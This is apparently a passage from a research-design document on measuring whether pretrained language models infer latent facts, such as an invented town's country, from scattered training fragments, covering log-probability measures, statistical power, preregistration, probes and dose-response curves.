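Sampling would take about 2,900 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 0.001 to 0.005. Reading the probability directly takes one pass through the model and involves no sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this wherever a model can answer without written reasoning. In his example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, it cuts the variance of the average score by two thirds compared with grading one sampled answer per question. Making the model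 always give its most likely answer would be worse than sampling, because it would hide the fivefold rise completely.

*Hubble* shows that the number of copies a model seems to need to memorise a passage depends on the measure. Wei and colleagues inserted Wikipedia passages into the training data different numbers of times, then tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The model's loss differed significantly between seen and unseen passages at four copies. An extraction test, in which the model had to continue a passage word for word, showed a difference only at 16 copies.

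Log-probability can also be more informative than accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. *Signal and Noise* (2025) replaced scores such as accuracy with the log-probability of the correct answer. On 90% of the benchmarks, this made results from models with 150 million parameters better at predicting which options would work best at 1 billion. The improvement was greatest on tasks that small models can't do at all. In *DataDecide* (2025), the probability of the correct answer predicted at least as well as any other measure for most small models, but measures that also penalise wrong answers tended to overtake it as the models approached the target size.

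### Four measures

The basic measure is the log-probability of the whole answer. If the answer $a$ consists of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and follows the prompt $q$, then for model $M$

$$\ell_M(a \mid q) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_M(a_j \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

The margin compares this with the average for a set $B$ of matched wrong answers:

$$m_M = \ell_M(a \mid q) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \ell_M(b \mid q)$$

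For Zelbrin, $B$ contains the other seven countries. A model that only learns to expect a European country after the name of an unfamiliar town gives all eight a higher probability, so the margin hardly changes.

A third option is to rank the right answer among all the candidates. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a version of this called exposure, for testing whether a model has memorised a secret code:

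$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |Y| - \log_2 r$$

Here $|Y|$ is the number of candidates and $r$ is the rank of the right one. A code that was not in the training data has a median exposure of 1, because it is equally likely to rank in either half of the list. Rank works well with thousands of candidates but poorly with eight. The probability of "Poland" could rise from 0.001 to 0.004 without overtaking a rival at 0.005, and once "Poland" ranks first, further gains don't change its rank. The top-ranked candidate may still not be what the model would write, since the model can also produce words outside the list.

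The fourth measure, a difference-in-differences, subtracts both the wrong answers and the twin run:

$$\text{gain} = m_{\text{injected}} - m_{\text{twin}}$$

The following hypothetical log-probabilities show what it removes.

| | Poland | Average of the other seven | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected run | −4.1 | −5.2 | 1.1 |
| Twin run | −5.3 | −5.9 | 0.6 |
| Difference | 1.2 | 0.7 | **0.5** |

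"Poland" gained 1.2 nats, but the wrong countries gained 0.7, so only 0.5 nats are specific to the right answer. The twin's margin of 0.6 means the model already favoured Poland for this name without any fragments.

A general shift towards one country, such as Austria, can still distort a single town's margin, but it cancels out in the average over a group of eight towns, one for each country.

The largest model in the full budget has no twin. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use an earlier checkpoint of the same run instead. The method measures how much the log-likelihood of a batch has changed since just before the model trained on it, then subtracts the average change over the same period for text the model never trained on. It assumes that, without training on the batch, both log-likelihoods would have changed by the same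 amount on average, which random assignment helps to ensure. It also assumes that training on the batch has no effect before it happens. The method suits towns whose fragments all arrive late in the run. For towns with fragments from the start, the earlier checkpoint is an untrained model, so it is simpler to compare them with the control towns at the end of the run.

### Writing the test sentences

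A pretrained model continues text and may not answer a question, so the tests should be unfinished sentences that put the town's name before the answer. Several kinds of test are useful, because when the answer's log-probability doesn't rise, the result is easier to interpret if the experimenter knows what the model did learn.

| Unfinished sentence | What a gain on the right ending would show |
|---|---|
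| A fragment, cut off before its distance | The model memorised part of the fragment |
| "Measured from Delhi, Zelbrin lies at a distance of" | It learned one of the town's distances |
| "Measured from Tokyo, Zelbrin lies at a distance of" | It can work out a distance that no fragment gave |
| "Zelbrin is a town in" | It inferred the country |
| "Most people in Zelbrin speak" | It can use the country to infer something else |

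Only the last two differ enough in form from the fragments to test inductive out-of-context reasoning, because they share no reference city, number or unit with any fragment. The test can use each country's main language, which is different for all eight, but not its currency, because five of them use the euro.

Testing a model on text in a different form from its training data can hide what it has learned or even reverse the measured effect. When Wei and colleagues inserted WinoGrande questions in multiple-choice form and tested them as sentences with a gap, accuracy fell as they inserted more copies. Several test forms and a two-sided statistical test are therefore worth using.

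Clues inside a fragment can also stop the model from learning about the town. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write replies containing four-digit codes. If the prompt included the code, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B learned to copy it. When they then removed the code from the prompt, the code's median exposure was below 1.2 out of a maximum of 13.3, even after 64 repetitions. The median reached that maximum by 16 repetitions if the prompt had never included the code. A fragment that mentions the flight time before the distance could cause the same problem, because the model could predict the distance from the flight time without learning where Zelbrin is.

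Results in *Connecting the Dots* varied a lot with the wording of a question, so each kind of test needs perhaps ten differently worded versions. The experimenter can choose versions that work for real towns before looking at any results for invented towns.

**Length.** Longer answers have lower log-probabilities simply because they contain more tokens. *Signal and Noise* divides the log-probability by the number of bytes in the answer, and *Hubble* divides it by the length of the sequence. For country names, it is better to pick candidates with the same number of tokens and compare their total log-probabilities. If a tokeniser splits "Romania" into "Rom" and "ania", nearly all the information is in the first token, so dividing by two would halve the measured gain. Scoring only the first token is risky, though. *Writability and the Pathway* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) did this when editing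 the memory tables of a large Qwen model. In one batch of 24 answers, the top-ranked token after the edit was blank space in five cases.

### Learning the pool of answers

A model can learn which answers are common before it learns which answer is correct for each person. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people. The models quickly learned the overall distribution of birthplaces, employers and other details. Their performance then stalled before they began to learn about individuals, and the length of the stall was almost proportional to the number of people.

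To tell these phases apart, Zucchet and colleagues calculated the lowest loss a model can reach without learning anything about individuals. It equals the entropy of the answers, which for eight equally common countries is $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats. A model with a lower average loss over all the towns must have learned something about particular towns. A higher loss doesn't rule this out, because the model may give much of its probability to words outside the list.

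The main experiment by Gao and colleagues shows how large the effect of a familiar answer pool can be. They attached new memory tables to GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, and trained the tables on 50 invented facts, such as the year a place called Altherion was founded. Another 50 invented entities were left out of training as controls. In every run, the model learned to complete all 50 training sentences.

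They then looked for control intrusion, in which the model gives a trained entity's answer when prompted about a control. When the prompt had the same form as the training sentences, this happened for 68 to 81% of the controls, depending on which parameters they trained. It happened for 4 to 31% when the prompt was a question. The probability of the controls' own answers also rose, though no training sentence had linked the controls to those answers.

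| Average gain, in nats per token | Trained facts | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the training form | 5.1 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Questions | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.64 to 0.89 |

On questions, the controls gained about 62% as much as the trained facts in all four versions of the experiment. Without controls, that part of the gain would have looked like knowledge of the facts. Overlapping answers explain some of the controls' gain, since 35 of the 50 controls shared an answer with a trained entity. Always giving the most common trained answer of the right type would have been correct for 38% of the trained facts and 26% of the controls. The exact percentages won't apply to pretraining, because the model saw the same 50 sentences about 400 times each. But Zelbrin's experiment has only eight possible answers, so the same problem is likely there.

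None of the replies to questions matched the expected answer exactly, even though the answer's log-probability had risen by at least 1 nat. This was partly because exact-match scoring rejects correct answers that include extra words. When Gao and colleagues gave unmodified GPT-2 the relevant fact in the prompt, 49 of its 50 replies contained the right answer, but only two consisted of nothing else.

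Control towns can't correct for interference between towns. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that codes repeated only four times had a median exposure of 3.4, equivalent to ranking the right code around 970th out of 10,000, when every code in the run had that dose. When the run also included codes with higher doses, the median reached the maximum of 13.3, which means the right code ranked first. This was fine-tuning, where the codes were a much larger part of the data, but the dose plan also mixes doses in one run, so a smaller run with only the lower doses would be a useful check.

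### One passage in 32 training runs

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured what a single passage does to a pretraining run. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch, each on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. They used eight random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data, and trained four models per seed. At step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate reached its peak, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch for three of the four models. The replacements differed only in a stretch of 194 tokens:

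- a passage about Jimmie Nicol, who briefly stood in as the Beatles' drummer
- a similar passage about Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist
- random characters.

The fourth model was an unmodified twin. All four had exactly the same parameters until that step.

To measure what a model had learned from a passage, Speck and Shepard compared that model with the one that had seen the other passage. This cancels out any effect common to both injected runs. A positive gain means that the model that had seen the passage predicted it better.

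| Passage | Gain fifty steps later | Gain at the end | Minimum detectable effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist | 0.039 nats | 0.010 nats (p = 0.25) | 0.025 nats |
| Real drummer | 0.044 nats | −0.009 nats (p = 0.71) | 0.079 nats |

Both early gains appeared in all eight seeds, but neither was distinguishable from zero by the end of training. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that an experiment would find with a stated probability, here 80%.

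The evidence of forgetting is much stronger for the pianist than for the drummer. The pianist's original gain was 1.6 times the minimum detectable effect, so the experiment would probably have detected it if it had lasted in full. A rough calculation from the reported figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.03 nats, so up to 70% of the gain could still have survived. The drummer's original gain was smaller than the minimum detectable effect, so the final result can't rule out that all of it remained.

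The effect became harder to detect partly because the noise grew. By the same calculation, the standard error at the end was more than twice its early value for the pianist and about six times its early value for the drummer. Injected models drifted away from their twins regardless of the content of the injected text, and random characters caused almost as much drift as prose. The distance between the models' parameters rose from about 1.4 at step 249 to 220 around the middle of training.

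This drift can also produce false positives. At the end of training, one group of injected models differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on a passage they had never seen. The difference was larger than either of the real gains, had the same sign in all eight seeds, and was significant after correction for nine tests. A comparison with the twins alone would have made this look like learning, as with the scientific papers in Banaei and colleagues' run.

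The experiment on latent facts should therefore measure log-probabilities throughout training as well as at the end. If a gain appears soon after the fragments and then fades, the model forgot what it had learned. If no gain ever appears, the model either learned nothing or learned too little to detect. Measurements just before and about fifty steps after some of the fragments would also let the experimenter calculate effectivity and retainability, as defined by Chang and colleagues.

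Measurements can be frequent because each one takes less compute than a single training step. The dose plan has about 1,600 towns, including the shuffled and plainly stated ones, so testing eight countries with ten prompts for each town means scoring 128,000 short sentences. But the gain from a single fragment will probably be much smaller than the gains Speck and Shepard saw. Their passage made up 0.07% of its batch, about 26 times the share of a 60-token fragment in a batch of 2.1 million tokens, and they tested the passage itself rather than an inference from it.

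### How many latent facts the experiment needs

Miller gives a formula for the minimum detectable effect when two models answer the same questions. For two separate groups of $n$ towns, such as a real arm and its shuffled control, it becomes

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gain between towns. The value 1.96 sets the rate of false positives at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a true effect at 80%. Nobody has measured $\sigma$ for latent facts, so the two values in this table are hypothetical.

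| Towns per arm | Detectable gain if σ = 1 nat | Detectable gain if σ = 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 nats | 0.20 nats |
| 400 | 0.20 nats | 0.10 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.125 nats | 0.063 nats |
| 4,000 | 0.063 nats | 0.031 nats |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many towns. With a spread of 1 nat, a test with the planned 100 towns per dose could detect a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.0015 but would probably miss a rise to 0.0011. Detecting a gain of 0.04 nats, about the size of the early gains in *Learned, Then Lost*, would take 9,800 towns per arm.

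Reducing the spread also increases sensitivity. Some names suggest a country before any training on the fragments, and subtracting the twin run removes the part of that variation that both runs share. If the margins have a standard deviation of 1 nat in each run and a correlation of 0.9 between runs, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.45 nats. With 100 towns per arm, the detectable gain would then fall from 0.40 to 0.18 nats. But the correlation may be much lower after long training. Speck and Shepard found almost no correlation between models with the same seed on their main measure, so comparing those models barely reduced the noise. A pilot run should estimate both the spread and the correlation.

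The latent fact is the unit of analysis, so $n$ counts towns, not fragments or prompts. Ten prompts about Zelbrin all depend on whether the model has learned where Zelbrin is. If their results have a correlation of 0.8, treating them as ten independent observations would make the standard error nearly three times too small. Miller found a similar error on a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that ignored the grouping. The simplest solution is to average the results for each town and analyse one number per town. Adding prompts reduces the noise in that number but doesn't increase $n$.

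Chang and colleagues removed extreme values before averaging, which is reasonable when those values come from dividing by a number close to zero. In an experiment on latent facts, though, the extreme values might come from the few towns whose countries the model had inferred, so it is safer to keep every town and report the median alongside the mean.

### Deciding on the tests in advance

Five doses, five kinds of test sentence, three measures and four checkpoints give 300 possible comparisons. If the fragments had no effect, about 15 of these would still be significant at the 5% level. The experimenter should therefore preregister the analysis by publishing a dated plan before seeing any results.

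Speck and Shepard planned one main outcome and one comparison, so they needed no correction for multiple tests. The outcome was how much the loss rises along a straight line between the parameters of an injected model and its twin, and it showed no detectable difference between the two passages. They added the log-probability measurements later and labelled them as exploratory, although these revealed the early learning. They also disclosed that they reinterpreted the main comparison after seeing the result. They had planned it as a test of true against false text, but presented it as a test of whether the subject appears elsewhere in the corpus.

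For latent facts, a sensible main outcome is the average gain on the country sentences at the end of training for towns at the highest dose, compared with their shuffled controls. The plan should also specify the prompts, the candidate answers, the rules for excluding data and the minimum detectable effect.

Tests of the five separate doses need a correction for multiple comparisons. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by five, the next with 0.05 divided by four, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, but it also makes the tests less sensitive. With 100 towns per arm and a spread of 1 nat, the smallest detectable gain rises from 0.40 to 0.48 nats at the strictest step. For exploratory comparisons, the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected proportion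 of false positives among the significant results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either method to every comparison, including those the user might prefer not to report.

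## Probing the model's internal activations

A model could learn roughly where Zelbrin is without linking that position to the word "Poland", and the test sentences would then show no gain. Researchers can test for the position itself with a probe, which is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from the model's activations (the lists of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer).

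### Building a probe for Zelbrin

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used linear probes to recover the locations of real places. They ran 39,585 place names through Meta's Llama 2 models, saved the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear map from activations to latitude and longitude. Adapted to the invented towns, the procedure has five steps:

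1. Run several thousand real European towns through the finished model in a fixed phrase, such as "The town of Tarnów", and save the activations at the last token of each name.
2. Fit a linear map from these activations to the towns' coordinates, keeping some real towns aside.
3. Choose the layer where the map has the lowest error on the towns kept aside.
4. Run the invented towns through the model in the same phrase and apply the map unchanged.
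5. At each dose, compare the average distance between predicted and true positions with the average for the shuffled control.

The fit uses ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

Each row of $A$ holds the activations for one town, the corresponding row of $Y$ holds that town's coordinates, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each model needs its own probe because even twin runs can arrange the same information differently.

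For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Gurnee and Tegmark's probe had an R² of 0.88, meaning that it explained 88% of the variance in the places' positions. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer reached only 0.90. If the longitudes in a worldwide sample had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, an R² of 0.88 would still leave a typical error of about 24 degrees, roughly the difference in longitude between Dublin and Vienna. The probe for Zelbrin should therefore train on European towns only.

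Smaller regions are harder, though. The same model's R² was 0.80 for places in the United States and 0.22 for places in New York City. The *Pythia* models, some of which are close in size to the models planned here, did much worse than Llama 2, probably because they trained on less text. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), probes on still older models missed by 2,500 to 5,000 km on average. Warsaw and Vienna are less than 600 km apart, so the experimenter should first check that the probe can tell real Polish towns from real Austrian ones.

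The real towns should also resemble the invented ones in form. Park excluded cities whose code numbers began with a zero, because the activations for those cities formed separate clusters. The best comparison for Zelbrin is obscure towns whose names have the same number of tokens. The phrase before the name matters less, as long as it makes sense. A phrase asking for the location hardly changed Gurnee and Tegmark's results, but ten random tokens before the name made them clearly worse.

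The following results are hypothetical. A probe that placed every town in Vienna would have an average error of just over 1,000 km.

| Fragments per town | Error, real fragments | Error, shuffled control | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,040 km | 1,030 km | −10 km |
| 256 | 990 km | 1,030 km | 40 km |
| 1,024 | 900 km | 1,020 km | 120 km |
| 4,096 | 710 km | 1,020 km | 310 km |

If errors had a standard deviation of 500 km between towns, with 100 towns per arm we could reliably detect a reduction of about 200 km, so we would detect an effect only at the highest dose. Much of that spread exists because Dublin and Madrid are far from the centre and Vienna is not. Comparing real and shuffled towns near the same capital removes this part of the spread. If the standard deviation fell to 200 km, we could detect a reduction of about 80 km.

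### Why the probe must not train on the invented towns

An activation in a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters typically contains about 2,000 numbers. With that many inputs, a linear map can fit almost any set of positions for 100 towns perfectly, including the meaningless positions of the shuffled towns, so a perfect fit would not show that the model had inferred where the towns are.

Training on half of the invented towns and testing on the other half prevents this, but the probe could still rely on a pattern unrelated to the model's knowledge of real places. For example, when the training data for Park's probe included some of the invented cities, a flat map showed only a subtle difference between well and badly integrated cities, but a probe trained on 4,000 real cities failed completely on the badly integrated ones. Park suggests that fine-tuning on distances had stored these cities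 in "hidden spaces", directions in the activations that the model doesn't use for its other tasks.

A probe trained on real towns is therefore a stricter test, because it checks whether the model represents Zelbrin the same way as a real Polish town. The split-half probe is still worth running as a secondary analysis. If it succeeds where the main probe fails, the model has stored something about the invented towns' locations but has not connected it to its existing representation of real places.

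### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to label words by part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random label, used wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorising the labels.

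$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The more flexible probe was 0.1 points better at the real task and far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise a probe, didn't reliably help. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the linear probe was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

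For towns, the equivalent control gives each real town the coordinates of another real town, chosen at random. Even with these random coordinates, an unpenalised linear map with 2,048 inputs and 4,000 training towns would reach an R² of about 0.5 on the training towns, but it would do no better than chance on towns it had never seen. The invented towns are all new to the probe, so memorisation can't explain a good result on them. The probe could still use the spelling of a town's name, but names are assigned to countries at random, so spelling wouldn't favour the right answers on average.

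A narrower control would show whether the probe decodes a town's position or only its country. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might represent only that a place is in Poland, while the probe learns from its training data where Poland is. When they left a whole country out of that training data, the probe usually placed the country in the right direction relative to others but in the wrong absolute position. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could similarly score well just by recognising how far along a chain of reasoning an activation came from, so its control shuffled labels only among activations from the same position in the chain. For towns, the experimenter can shuffle coordinates only within each country. If the probe trained on the true coordinates does no better than this control on held-out real towns,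 it decodes little more than the country. That would still be enough for Zelbrin, whose latent fact is a country.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity on the grounds that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task doesn't resemble natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from a pretrained model looked unselective because it scored 74% on the control task, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises probes that need a lot of data or complexity, without the tuning that selectivity requires.

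### Where to look for an inferred fact

Wang and colleagues' work on steering vectors favours the town's name. To see what their single-layer add-ons had learned, they recorded what each added to the model's activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For nearly every pair of tokens, the two additions pointed along almost the same line. For Tokyo, an add-on or a directly trained vector worked only in layers 14 to 16, about a third of the way through the model. A probe of only the last layers might miss such an effect.

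However, there may be no single "Tokyo direction". On the Functions task, the trained vectors had little similarity to the obvious candidate, which is the difference between the model's activations for the real concept and for its code name. Training again with another random seed also produced a vector unlike the first. Many directions can apparently lead to the same inference, and a linear probe may detect only some of them.

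In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added invented tokens to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and trained only those tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the model's input. In one task, the training questions stated the order of some pairs of tokens, and the test questions covered other pairs. With varied training examples, average accuracy across all tasks was 65% for Llama and 60% for Mistral, against a baseline of 49%. When the training examples contained only the minimum information needed to deduce the answers, the results were inconclusive.

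The embeddings of the ordered tokens formed a curve like that of Llama's embeddings for the numbers 0 to 99. The abstract of the published version, *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that the core reasoning happens during training. That supports probing the name, since the result of the inference would already be there before any question. But these models could store new information only in their embeddings. In pretraining, every parameter can change, and Zelbrin's name consists of several tokens that also occur in other words. The embeddings of those tokens can hardly store one town's location, so the probe should start a few layers later, after the model has combined the tokens.

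The curve was also visible only after averaging the embeddings from ten runs, which worked because all ten used the same frozen model. Separate pretraining runs don't share a coordinate system, so the experimenter should average the probes' predictions rather than the raw activations.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, present a theory implying that probes should look for an inferred fact somewhere other than the person's name. They first fine-tuned five language models on invented people. The training data gave a fact about every person, such as a city of residence, but gave the matching implication, such as a language, for only a fifth of them. For the rest, the models ranked the right language at or near the top. The models also learned arbitrary pairings, such as a country with a programming language, though usually less well.

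To explain this, they analysed a transformer with a single attention layer, which copies information from earlier tokens to the position where the model predicts the next one. A value matrix selects what to copy, and an output matrix turns it into a prediction. Multiplying the two matrices together in advance leaves the range of functions the model can represent unchanged, but it changes what training finds:

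- **Separate matrices.** Training favours a solution with a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which tends to reuse the same few patterns for many people. The model therefore extends the pairing to people whose implication it never saw.
- **One combined matrix.** Training favours a small Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). Any entry that the training data doesn't require stays at zero, so the model memorises the examples and learns nothing about the missing implications.

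In the first case, the model's preference for the right implication over any wrong one is at least

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\; 1\right\}$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ and $m_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of people per pairing with and without a stated implication. The result is scaled so that the preference on training examples is at least 1. With one such person for every three without, the bound is 0.58, so a few examples can be enough.

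In this model, each person's input vector is fixed, and all learning happens in the attention layer's matrices. A probe at the name's input would therefore find nothing, but one at the last token of "Most people in Zelbrin speak" might, so both places are worth probing. However, the theory covers deduction from a stated fact, so at most it describes the step from Zelbrin's country to its language, not the inference of the country from distances.

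A linear representation may also need a high dose. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 24 types of fact, such as countries and their largest cities, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They approximated each model's step from subject to answer with a linear map, then tested whether using that map to edit the subject's activation changed the answer as intended. In OLMo 7B, this worked more than 90% of the time once subjects and answers had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in the pretraining data. In OLMo 1B, the threshold was about 4,000 times, close to the dose plan's maximum of 4,096. Zelbrin's fragments never mention Poland, so a weak result from a linear probe at lower doses would not be surprising.

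### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's answers. For example, *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how models can internally represent rules stated in the prompt and still not follow them, because the rules' contributions to the output are too small or cancel out.

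The usual check is to change the activation and see whether the answers shift. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probe. They fixed one such "time neuron" at different values while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film or book was written. The predicted decade changed in every case.

For towns, the experimenter can move the activation along the probe's own directions. The smallest change that shifts the predicted position by $\Delta$ is

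$$\delta = \Delta\,(\hat{W}^{\top}\hat{W})^{-1}\hat{W}^{\top}$$

The experimenter adds $\delta$ to the activation at the last token of the name and measures the log-probability of each country. Shifting the activation for a real Polish town towards Madrid should raise the log-probability of "Spain" more than a random change of the same length does. If it doesn't, the model probably isn't using these directions for countries, and there is little point in testing the invented towns.

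Success with Zelbrin would show only that the model responds to the direction. The model might respond just as strongly for a town with no fragments, since the experimenter supplied the information. Removing information is a better test of the fragments' effect. The experimenter sets the part of Zelbrin's activation that lies along the probe's directions to its average over the shuffled towns, then checks whether the gain for "Poland" disappears. The experimenter can also swap the activations of Zelbrin and an invented town near Madrid at the last token of each name. If the answers swap too, those activations carry the information that the model uses, whether or not the probe can read it.

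These interventions have limits:

- A large change can push the activation far outside its normal range, where the model's response may mean little.
- Location is correlated with language and climate, so moving a town towards Madrid may change the answer through one of those instead.
- A gain that survives removal might depend on another direction, as Wang and colleagues' dissimilar vectors suggest, or on another layer.
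- At low doses there may be no measurable gain to remove.

### When the probe and the log-probability disagree

The probe has an advantage when the model represents the town's position internally but can't yet turn that position into a country name. In Park's training runs, the probe's accuracy began to rise slightly before the model's answers improved. Merullo and colleagues found a similar lead for national foods. At one point in training, their edits worked 65% of the time, while the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly. Both comparisons scored the model's answers by accuracy, though, and the log-probability of the correct answer might have risen just as early as the probe's accuracy.

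Merullo and colleagues' attempt to estimate how often a name occurred in the training data is a fairer comparison. Estimates based on their linear maps were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, whereas those based on log-probability and accuracy were little better than guessing. But even the linear maps barely beat the baseline at estimating how often two names occurred together, which is closer to a dose.

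Log-probability works better than a probe when the information is somewhere the probe doesn't cover. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the linear edits worked for only 44%. Log-probability also measures the effect on the answer directly, without the probe's errors.

| Probe error falls | Log-probability of the country rises | Most likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
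| Yes | Yes | The model inferred the location and may be using it | Remove the probe's directions |
| Yes | No | The model has the position but doesn't connect it to the country, or the test sentences are poor | Try other sentences and a distance from a new city |
| No | Yes | The information is elsewhere or not linear | Swap activations between towns and probe the last token |
| No | No | No inference, or an effect too small for both measures | Check the plainly stated facts at the same dose |

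Each entry assumes that results were compared with the shuffled control and that the probe works on real towns. A "no" is also weak evidence if that measure's minimum detectable effect is large.

The log-probability gain should remain the main outcome, because the experiment tests whether a model can use a latent fact. A probe result alone would show that the fragments had changed how the model represents the town, which is weaker evidence of inductive out-of-context reasoning.

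## Fitting and interpreting the dose-response curve

After measuring the log-probability gain at each dose, the experimenter can fit a curve to the gains to estimate how many fragments the model would need before it named the right country. The estimate depends heavily on the formula used for the curve, because formulas that agree at the measured doses can diverge widely at higher doses.

### Four candidate curves

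In these formulas, $g$ is the gain in nats over the shuffled control and $N$ is the number of fragments.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies about learning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $g = kN$ | Every fragment adds the same amount |
| Power law | $g = kN^b$ | Each fragment adds less than the one before if $b < 1$, and more if $b > 1$ |
| Saturating S-curve | $g = G\,\dfrac{N^h}{N^h + N_{50}^h}$ | Growth slows as the gain approaches a ceiling $G$, and reaches half of it at $N_{50}$ fragments |
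| Threshold | $g = 0$ up to $N_0$, then $k(N - N_0)$ | The model keeps nothing until the fragments are frequent enough |

The dose-response curve can be linear even if the model forgets. If the effects of evenly spaced fragments add up and all fade at the same rate, the remaining effect of 4,000 fragments is still ten times that of 400. A power law with an exponent below 1 would suggest that later fragments mostly repeat what the model has already learned. An exponent above 1 would suggest that fragments are more useful in combination, for example because a distance from Delhi is of little use until the model has also learned one from New York.

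The S-curve has a slow start only if $h$ is greater than 1. With $h = 1$, it is almost straight at low doses and then flattens. A probability can't exceed 1, so a model that starts at a probability of 0.001 can gain at most 6.9 nats. Near that limit it is better to fit the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no ceiling.

### How a smooth rise can look like a jump

Suppose the gain grows in a straight line and the right answer starts at a probability of 0.001. These figures are hypothetical.

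| Fragments | Gain | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 nats | 0.11% |
| 1,024 | 0.4 nats | 0.15% |
| 4,096 | 1.6 nats | 0.50% |
| 16,384 | 6.4 nats | 60% |

Scoring only the model's replies would show a success rate of almost zero at 4,096 fragments and 60% at the next dose, even though the learning process had not changed in between. Longer answers make the jump steeper. If the probability of each token in a five-token answer rises from 50% to 90%, the probability of the whole answer rises from 3% to 59%.

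A real threshold would also appear in the log-probabilities, as zero gain at doses where the straight line predicts a detectable gain. Another check is to compare two tests, one where the model picks from eight countries and a harder one where it names a country freely. If the jump comes from the scoring, it should occur at a lower dose in the easier test, while a real threshold should occur at the same dose in both.

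Averaging can cause the opposite mistake, because the average gain rises smoothly when every town has a sharp threshold but the thresholds differ. An average of 0.45 nats could mean that all 100 towns gained 0.45, or that seven towns gained 6.5 and the rest gained nothing. In the second case, the model would already name the right country for seven towns. The experimenter should plot each town's gain at each dose to tell these cases apart.

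### A threshold in pretraining

The best evidence for a real threshold comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed web text with short biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They trained small models from scratch on 32 billion tokens of this mixture and had them complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is". The mixing ratio was the biographies' share of the training tokens. The results below are from models with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies, averaged over three random seeds.

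| Mixing ratio | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10%, 15% and 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a ratio of 20%, Gu and colleagues extended the run to 512 billion tokens, so the model saw each biography about 3,000 times, and recall stayed near zero. The validation loss, which doesn't sort answers into right and wrong, also showed the transition, so the scoring alone can't explain the transition.

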